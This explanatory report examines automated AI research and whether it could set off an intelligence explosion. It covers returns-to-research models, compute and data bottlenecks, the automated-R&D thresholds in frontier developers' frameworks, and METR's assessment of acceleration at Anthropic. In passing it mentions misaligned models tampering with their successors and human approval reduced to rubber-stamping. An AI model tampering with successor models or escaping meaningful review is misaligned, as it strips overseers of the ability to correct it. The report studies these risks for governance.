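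The reply is weakest when the danger is a small group with secret capabilities, because the supervisors may belong to that group. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring outside evaluation before a company uses a model internally, or placing independent auditors inside certain companies, citing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Auditors could make use of the developer's control over its models without leaving the developer to check itself, but they would need to understand research that the company's own staff may be struggling to follow.

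## How automated research could speed itself up

Faulty successors and secret capabilities would be dangerous even if AI progress continued at its present pace. But automated research could also speed up that progress, because it produces AI systems that are better at research.

Suppose a developer has enough computers to run 1,000 research agents and sets them to improve its software, meaning the algorithms, code, data and training methods behind a model. After some months, the agents find a way to run the model with half the computation. The developer can now run 2,000 agents on the same machines, all working on the next improvement. If they halve the computation again, the developer can run 4,000. It could instead use the freed computation for training and get 1,000 smarter agents.

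Doubling the workforce may not speed up progress, because the agents probably found the easiest savings first and the next halving will be harder. Progress speeds up only if 2,000 agents find the next halving in less time than 1,000 agents took to find the last one, and it slows down if they take longer.

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, introduced the idea in the 1960s. He thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could outdo people at all intellectual work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, that even full automation may not bring an explosion if new ideas become harder to find at a fast enough rate, or if the AI agents doing the research run short of something else they need.

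The ability to design weapons doesn't create a comparable feedback loop. A pathogen designed with a model's help, for example, is no use for training the next model. Hacking ability comes closer, because a model that finds flaws in other people's code can probably also fix a training program. But the model would then be speeding up AI development by doing AI research, which a trigger for AI research automation would cover.

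Revenue from any capability that customers will pay for also speeds up AI research, though more weakly, by buying more computers. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in their model but expect the wider economic loops to be slower. Building a data centre takes much longer than installing a better model on machines the developer already has.

### The returns to research effort

Economists have a standard equation for the race between a growing workforce and ideas that get harder to find, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A be the level of the software, so that doubling A halves the computation needed for a given job. Let E be the amount of research labour. The speed at which A rises is then

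dA/dt = k · E^λ · A^(1−b)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress extra labour buys. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The number b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, a team of fixed size improves the software half as fast, in percentage terms, each time A doubles.

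That percentage rate is the pace of progress, g. Dividing the equation by A gives

g = k · E^λ · A^(−b)

Full automation ties E to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many agents. Putting A in place of E (and letting k absorb the difference in units) leaves g proportional to A^(λ−b). The returns to research effort, r, are defined as λ divided by b, so λ − b is the same as b(r−1), and

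g is proportional to A^(b(r−1))

As software improves, progress speeds up if r is above 1, which makes the exponent positive, and slows down if r is below 1, because new ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows.

To see how this plays out over time, note that A grows at the rate g, so g itself grows at the rate b(r−1)·g. Solving for g gives

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − c·t), with c = b(r−1)·g₀

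where g₀ is the pace at the moment of full automation and t is the time since then.

Suppose c is 0.6 per year, which roughly matches Chan and colleagues' estimate that progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half. The table shows the pace multiplier, which is how many times faster progress is than at the moment of full automation. It also covers the cases where r is exactly 1, which makes c zero, and where r is low enough to make c −0.6.

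| Months since full automation | r above 1 (c = 0.6) | r = 1 (c = 0) | r below 1 (c = −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 15 | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 18 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

When r is above 1, the pace takes ten months to double and only eight more to reach ten times its starting level, which leaves little time to verify and respond. A year's worth of progress at the original pace would then take about five weeks. When r is 1, the software keeps improving at a steady percentage rate. When r is below 1, it improves more and more slowly. In this example the pace halves after 20 months and takes 15 years to fall to a tenth.

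Research could speed up greatly at the start even if r is low. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers alone could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ, if expert-level agents cost about as much to run as today's systems. If that many agents started work at once, the pace of progress might jump immediately, and r would determine whether it then kept rising or fell back. Their year-and-a-half estimate starts from the recent pace of progress and leaves out any such jump.

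### The evidence on r

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. For three subfields of AI research, the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all in the range where progress would accelerate. But the 90% intervals are wide, at about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes the possibility that progress would fade.

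Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and b is 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling of A raises the pace by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, based on recent improvements in training efficiency, and calculate that nine doublings would take about 17 months.

The time to a tenfold speed-up varies a lot within the range of central estimates. With the same starting pace and b at about 1, the formula gives roughly 29 months if r is 1.2 and six or seven months if r is 1.9.

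The average λ is also suspiciously high. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers much more than doubles their progress, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. The estimates may be too high because computing power grew alongside the research workforce, and some of the gains attributed to researchers came from the extra computing power. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimated r would then be too high for a period in which computing power grows slowly.

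Estimates of r could also be too high or too low for other reasons. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the people who have published papers in a subfield. If important ideas came from a neighbouring field that grew faster or slower, their estimate would be wrong. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, so the true r could be higher. Economists have mostly tested these equations on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether they work for a field that doubles every few months.

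Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and they want experiments. On this evidence, an r above 1 seems more likely than not, but it is nowhere near established.

An easier question is whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself today, while people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. That works out to about 9% a point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. At 15% a point, the same 16 points would have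 made staff more than nine times as productive.

So the loop was probably too weak over that period to keep accelerating without more staff or computers. But 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

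### Diminishing returns and the room left to improve

Because b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, r accounts for ordinary diminishing returns, but not for a hard limit on improvement. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, engineers can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect limits like this to produce growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process, runs out of improvements to make there, and then slows down.

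A ceiling matters only if progress reaches it before the acceleration becomes dangerous. By Chan and colleagues' figures, progress becomes ten times faster once software is about 370 times as efficient as at the start, a gain of between two and three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that 6 to 16 orders of magnitude remain after full automation. Even at the low end, progress could become ten times faster well before it reached the ceiling. But nobody has a good way to measure how much room is left.

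### Computing power for experiments

Research agents also need computers to test their ideas. Testing a new training method, for example, requires training a model with it. If 2,000 agents share the machines that 1,000 used before, each gets half as much computing time, and some may have to wait.

How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for scarce computing power, such as by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this as the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. If it is above 1, extra labour can replace computing power well enough for an intelligence explosion to be possible. The shortage eventually limits what the agents can contribute if it is below 1. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to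 find so quickly that human researchers could cause one without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in that period, so how far the companies shifted from staff towards computing suggests how interchangeable the two are. When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, well above the dividing line. They then counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, which get more expensive as the models grow. The elasticity fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

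These results support opposite conclusions, and neither is very reliable. They come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. In one of Whitfill and Wu's own checks, pricing computing power differently lowers the higher estimate to 0.89, just below the threshold.

Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. Their estimates would not be affected if the real ratio was different but constant. If it changed over the decade, as it easily could have, both estimates might be wrong, and they warn that the one near zero could be badly wrong.

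Better software alone does not solve this problem. It makes experiments cheaper, but it also lets developers train larger models for the same money, so an experiment at the new frontier costs as much as before. The agents would have to keep getting better at using small experiments to predict what will work in large ones. Researchers already do this to some extent, but nobody knows how far it can go.

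Research could also accelerate a lot before a shortage of computing power stopped the acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula in which the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is about 0.83, so computing power eventually holds research back. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software progress about 30 times faster. If the elasticity were near zero, they would speed it up very little. The size of the acceleration therefore depends on how strong the bottleneck is, which existing data don't yet show.

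### Data

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are more capable than they are.

Developers have partly got around this by using reinforcement learning on practice problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming tasks. AI can also help make the practice problems. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that an employee of a frontier company used internal AI tools to create about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself.

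This works well for AI research because many of its results are easy to check. For example, researchers can measure whether a training method reaches the same score with less computing. It works less well in biology, where checking a result may require an experiment that takes months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider acceleration more likely in the near term in "narrow" abilities, such as coding, mathematics and improving algorithms, than in all abilities at once.

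If automated research sped up progress mainly in coding, it might do little for medicine or the wider economy at first. But it could quickly make models better at hacking, because a successful break-in, like working code, is easy to check.

### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 90 for coding and running experiments and 10 for deciding what to try. If agents do the coding and experiments instantly but people still decide what to try at their old speed, the project takes 10 days. Making the agents better at their part won't shorten it further. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, and it means that even a small share of human work can limit how fast the whole project goes.

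The example assumes that the human share stays the same. As models improve, they might also take over some of the deciding, which would raise the limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how better software both makes AI researchers cheaper to run and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. While some tasks still need people, the weaker of these two effects determines whether an intelligence explosion occurs. For example, millions of cheap agents are of limited use if they all have to wait for the same people to make decisions.

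The task that researchers most often expect to resist automation is choosing good ideas, or "research taste". For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that any model can produce a long list of ideas, and that the real difficulty is telling the good ones from the bad.

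Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models released in 2025 did better than people half the time, while Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The comparison tested individual decisions, and planning a year of research is harder. But according to METR measurements cited by Chan and colleagues, the length of task that AI can finish has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, by mid-2028 AI would be able to finish projects that take a person several months.

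### Long training runs

Even perfect researchers would have to wait for a model to finish training, and a frontier run can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of one self-improvement cycle the "generation time" and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it.

In the formula above, setting c to 0.6 makes the pace ten times its starting level after 18 months and infinite after 20. An infinite pace is impossible, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in one. The error comes from assuming that each improvement goes back into research immediately. Ord shows that if a generation has a minimum length, progress can never become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvements are. Progress could still speed up for a while, but it would probably then settle into rapid, steady growth before eventually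 levelling off.

The speed-up could still be large. If each generation took three months, there would be six in 18 months. To make the software 370 times as efficient in that time, each generation would need to be about 2.7 times as efficient as the last. At the recent rate of progress, software gets about 1.6 times as efficient in three months. The agents would have to improve on that rate considerably, but they would not need near-infinite speed.

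Developers can also shorten the wait by retraining an existing model instead of starting from scratch, or by changing the tools around it, which Ord says can take seconds. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient, so the runs could get shorter. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Long training runs therefore seem more likely to limit an acceleration than to prevent one.

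Ord adds that progress could be dangerous even without an explosion in the mathematical sense. If automation made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### What the sceptics dispute

Toner and colleagues held a workshop in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress towards very advanced systems or slower progress that would level off much earlier. Participants reached no consensus on which was more likely, but most agreed that an explosion was possible and worth preparing for.

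The workshop's report describes three ways the faster group could be wrong. In a "fizzle", AI automates more and more research, but the results are too small to keep the loop going. People who expect this dispute that r is above 1. Those who expect Amdahl's law to limit the speed-up dispute that full automation will happen, because they think some tasks will stay with people. Those who hold the "expanding pie" view dispute that there is a fixed list of tasks to automate. They expect that each time AI takes over some of the work, further progress will need something new from people. In that case progress could still be very fast, but people would remain central to it.

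Field and colleagues found similar doubts in their interviews with 25 researchers, 16 of whom were sceptical of explosive growth for technical reasons. Participants raised computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. One PhD student doubted that the language models of the time could produce groundbreaking ideas. Only two participants clearly rejected the premise that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

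Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. This might be because company researchers see newer models and have watched earlier objections fail. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics are biased too, since some said that talking about an intelligence explosion could damage their reputation. The sample is also small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part.

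Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's new code. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he thinks this shows that AI is helpful, rather than "a great leap". He disputes the inference from more code to much faster research, and he has a point, because code is only one part of research and more of it need not mean better models. The 9% estimate also suggests that the gains so far fall short of a self-sustaining acceleration.

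Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accuses the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days before it published its warning, so some suspicion of motives is reasonable. But the case for the loop doesn't depend only on what companies say about themselves. Chan's co-authors include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders mostly have to trust the companies, however, for data on how much automation happens inside them.

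In *State of play of AI progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert disputes that rapid progress on tests will add up to a rapid rise in intelligence. He expects AI to become reliable at many tasks without becoming intelligent enough to transform whole fields. Software engineers would have much better tools but face largely the same constraints. If he is right and the same holds for AI research, an AI developer could automate much of it and see only a moderate speed-up.

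Forecasts have mostly put the chance of an explosion well below half. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The paper calls the evidence on r inconclusive but recommends preparing for an r above 1. In a separate exercise from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave an 8% chance. These forecasts all predate the rapid automation of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would say now.

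More data may not settle the argument. Toner and colleagues give the example of models in 2025 that had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor tools and predict that the problem would soon disappear. Similarly, when AI automates another research task, one side takes it as evidence that the loop is getting stronger, while the other thinks the easy tasks are running out.

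Ord finds a mathematical version of the same difficulty. The speed of progress over a limited period cannot establish whether an explosion is under way without strong assumptions about what happens next. A developer could measure r accurately this year and still predict next year's value wrongly, because r might fall if the agents ran short of computing power or rise if they took over the remaining human tasks.

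## Defining the threshold and measuring whether it has been crossed

A developer can't wait for economists to agree on r before it writes a trigger, and the trigger has to be a condition that somebody can check. For automated research, the developer could check what a model can do, such as whether it could take over a junior researcher's job, or how fast its models are improving compared with some earlier period.

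A threshold on a model's research ability and a threshold on the pace of AI progress can be crossed at different times. Suppose a company's newest model is poor at planning research but does so much of the coding that the company's models improve twice as fast as before. The model would fail a test of whether it can replace a researcher, but the company would already have crossed the threshold on pace. A new model might also pass every test of research skill in the week it finishes training, months before the company measures any faster progress.

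### The thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic first based its threshold on what a model can do, and has moved towards basing it on how fast AI progresses. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. A model reaches the first if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the second if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined gain from more computing power and better algorithms.

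*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases the two conditions in the July 2026 version. Anthropic must observe or expect improvement in its models' overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, explains the change.

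The words "or expect" came to matter in November 2026. Early that month, Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it amended the prospectus to say that it had. Zinner points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On November 9, it had published a report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with acknowledged uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

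Meeting the threshold doesn't alone oblige Anthropic to stop training. The company's remaining promises to delay apply when it has, or is about to have, a model that meets the threshold, so an expected model could count. The promises also depend on its competitors' situation.

OpenAI's 2025 framework, which the company plans to revise, has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. "Critical" means fully automated AI research. A model reaches it either by being a better research scientist than any human (the leading indicator) or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months (the lagging indicator).

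At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to a real trigger for halting, although another clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them.

Google DeepMind's framework (version 3.0) has one threshold for acceleration and one for automation. A model crosses the acceleration threshold if its use in AI development has made progress substantially faster than historical rates, but the framework gives no number for "substantially". It crosses the automation threshold if it can do all the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. A model that could replace ten researchers for a hundred times their cost would not count, which seems reasonable because it would be too expensive to run for long.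 The company's main responses are tighter security for the weights and a safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable) before it uses such a model internally at scale.

Other developers vary. In METR's comparison from December 2025, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon also cover automated AI research, while Meta and G42 do not.

### Davidson's threshold and its warning signs

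Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposes a threshold for a narrower quantity, the pace of software progress. He measures this pace by how quickly better algorithms and data reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. If a company used to halve that requirement every 12 months, he would treat any AI that lets it do so every 4 months as very dangerous.

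A company at that threshold would need an eighth of the computing power after one year, instead of half. Davidson compares the gain to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year without any extra computing power, but says it would be scarier because the starting models would already be extremely capable. He thinks AI would probably have to automate more than three quarters of AI research tasks to cause a threefold speed-up.

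He doesn't want companies to wait for it. They should pause development at either of two warning signs unless strong protections are in place.

One sign is that the pace of software progress has already doubled. Davidson counts it as doubled if three years' worth of progress at the 2020 to 2023 pace happens in 18 months or less and AI is a plausible cause. He chose a long period because a few lucky discoveries could make progress look fast over a shorter one. If AI is very likely the cause, he accepts a year's worth of progress in six months. Companies would measure progress every two months and pause at least temporarily while they worked out whether AI was responsible.

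This sign would fail if progress accelerated suddenly, because a company could go from double to triple the old pace before it had enough data to tell. The other sign is therefore whether AI can do many research tasks on its own. A company might give a model ten tasks and argue that if it can't do five of them, it can't speed up research much. The tasks only have to be easy enough that a model capable of tripling the pace would almost certainly pass. They don't have to show how large the speed-up would be.

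If a company still doubts the result when a model passes, Davidson suggests giving a few employees access and running a randomised trial to see how much more work they get done. A company that decides to continue should reconsider each month for six months.

The protections he asks for include security that could keep out a well-resourced state, safeguards that stop a misaligned model from tampering with its successors, and a responsible outside organisation that signs off on major decisions. He also suggests a limit on how fast the company may advance. He calls the proposal a rough research note, and he only sketches the protections.

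| Threshold | What it measures | Level | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pace of overall progress, observed or expected | 2 times the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | Delay, but only in some competitive situations |
| OpenAI, High | Effect on researchers' work | Like a mid-career engineer assisting each researcher | Security during development and safeguards before release |
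| OpenAI, Critical | Ability or observed pace | A superhuman research scientist, or 5 times the pace of 2024 for several months | Halt to development until safeguards are specified |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Observed pace | "Substantially" above historical rates | Tighter security and a safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability | The work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at similar cost | Still tighter security and a safety case |
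| Davidson | Pace of software progress | 3 times the pace of 2020 to 2023 | Pause at an earlier warning sign unless protections are ready |

### Routine development and recursive self-improvement

All of these thresholds have to allow some automation, because AI developers have always used software to improve software. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (an American non-profit), Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

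It makes sense to ask about configurations, because the same model can be harmless in one and worrying in another. A researcher who asks an agent to test three learning rates and then picks one is doing routine work, however clever the agent is. But it is clearly recursive self-improvement when a group of agents decides which experiments to run, changes the training code based on the results and starts training the next model, which then takes over the agents' work, even if a person could in principle have stopped it at any point.

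Most current work is somewhere between human-led and fully automated research. An agent may choose the experiments while a person approves the change, but if that person approves nearly everything, the approval may not affect the result. A threshold based only on whether people remain involved would be easy to satisfy by having one engineer approve proposals with little scrutiny. It would be better to measure how often people reject or alter what the agents propose, and whether anyone would notice a bad proposal.

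The pace of research also has to be measured separately from whether the loop has closed. A company's research could speed up a great deal without the loop closing, if people kept choosing the direction and agents did nearly everything else.

### Thresholds that fire late

A company that measures pace can detect a speed-up only after it has happened. OpenAI's lagging indicator is a good test of how serious this drawback is.

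Suppose progress suddenly jumps to five times the 2024 pace and stays there. If "several months" means six, then before the indicator fired, OpenAI would make as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the 2024 pace. If it means three, OpenAI would make 15 months' worth.

The indicator works better when progress jumps once and then holds steady than when it keeps accelerating. In the accelerating example from the previous section, the pace doubles after ten months and reaches five times its starting level after 16. When the indicator fires three months later, the pace is 20 times the starting level. By then the company has made about five years' worth of progress at the starting pace, nearly half of it in those last three months. A threshold at double the pace would have fired nine months earlier, after about 14 months' worth of progress. The 20-fold figure is probably too high,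 because training runs take time, but the order of events doesn't depend on it.

So the objection is right about OpenAI's wording. It also applies to Davidson's first warning sign, which is met only after three years' worth of progress. But his sign is met at a lower speed of progress, when a company has more time left to react.

A single unusually good model could make progress in one generation look five times as fast as in the last, and a company that stopped training each time this happened would soon abandon the rule. Waiting to see whether the faster pace lasts reduces false alarms but delays the response, and any threshold based on observed pace involves this tradeoff.

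OpenAI's wording also leaves unclear what counts as a generational improvement. The framework offers the step from its o1 model to its o3 model as an example but gives no measure of how far apart two models must be, so two people at the company could disagree about the same pair. The baseline pace of progress is uncertain too. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how long better algorithms take to halve the computing power that pretraining needs, and the top of its 95% interval, 14.3 months, is about three times the bottom, 4.5 months.

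Anthropic's "or expect" wording partly addresses the delay by letting the company act on a forecast. But a forecast is easier to skew than a measurement, and a company that would rather not cross a threshold can lower its forecast slightly.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on actual pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

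METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what a good answer looks like.

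The published figure compares how fast Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. METR found that it rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 until METR counted recent internal models, which outsiders can't use. With public models alone, a reader could still believe that Anthropic had made one big jump with the first Mythos model and otherwise continued as before.

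Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the higher figure could still be right. The unresolved difference is large, since 1.4 would be a noticeable but not dramatic speed-up.

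METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and even responsible if a faster race is dangerous, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in protecting its trade secrets.

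METR was at least able to disclose that the report had redactions and which conclusions depended on them. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which its own staff and Anthropic's researchers found hard to combine, so the full report would probably not settle the matter either. The published numbers are evidence of a real acceleration, though its size is uncertain, and the case that AI caused most of it depends heavily on trusting METR.

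### Had Anthropic already crossed the line?

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also had access to a private version, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative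 than "less than two".

It is hard to call the public statement false, but a reader who saw only "not yet" would have come away with the wrong idea of how close the company was. Nobody can measure research progress to within 2%. Any precise threshold has this weakness when the measurement is imprecise, and the company that makes the measurement also decides which side of the threshold to report.

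In an earlier report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR (2026) accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, but found the argument inadequate because the survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Anthropic's July threshold, which measures pace, covers that possibility.

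On November 6, Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced the same conclusion four days later. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's number doesn't exactly match the wording of the threshold.

METR's estimate could be too high because it is for well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold covers overall capabilities. It could also be too low because of its baseline. Anthropic's baseline is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. METR's runs to October 2025, by which time Anthropic's engineers had been using its coding agent for months. If AI had already raised the pace by then, the acceleration since Anthropic's baseline would be larger than 1.9.

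AI's share of the acceleration also matters. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7, which is not a doubling on a strict reading. But Anthropic's actual wording probably requires only that AI plausibly explain the acceleration.

Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had predicted a smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment came out.

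### What a doubling would mean for researchers

Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra works through the reason in steps.

AI capabilities improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and computing power still contributes one, software has to contribute three. So software progress must be three times as fast, or about 2.5 times if software was already the larger contributor.

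Cotra also assumes that labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to software progress, which grows with the square root of each. With computing power fixed, tripling software progress would then take nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, she gets a range of four to nine. She then raises her estimate to perhaps ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate.

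The agreement is only weak confirmation, because METR's criticism of the February survey is a reason not to rely on staff estimates, and the square-root rule is an assumption about how well labour can replace computing power.

The conversion shows that thresholds with similar numbers can be far apart. Davidson's warning sign is a doubling of software progress. In the example with equal contributions, that would raise total progress from two units to three, an overall speed-up of only 1.5 times. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of overall progress, which would require software to move about three times as fast. Davidson considers roughly that level very dangerous, so a company that followed his note would have paused well before reaching Anthropic's threshold.

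### Figures on automated work

Companies also publish figures on how much of the work AI does. These figures are easier to collect than estimates of pace, but less relevant to a threshold's purpose.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output. Anthropic believes the true gain at the time was somewhat lower, and that its eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates productivity. Anthropic also tracks how often its coding agent finishes a task without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judges whether the agent succeeded.

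Tests with fixed goals show the fastest gains. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

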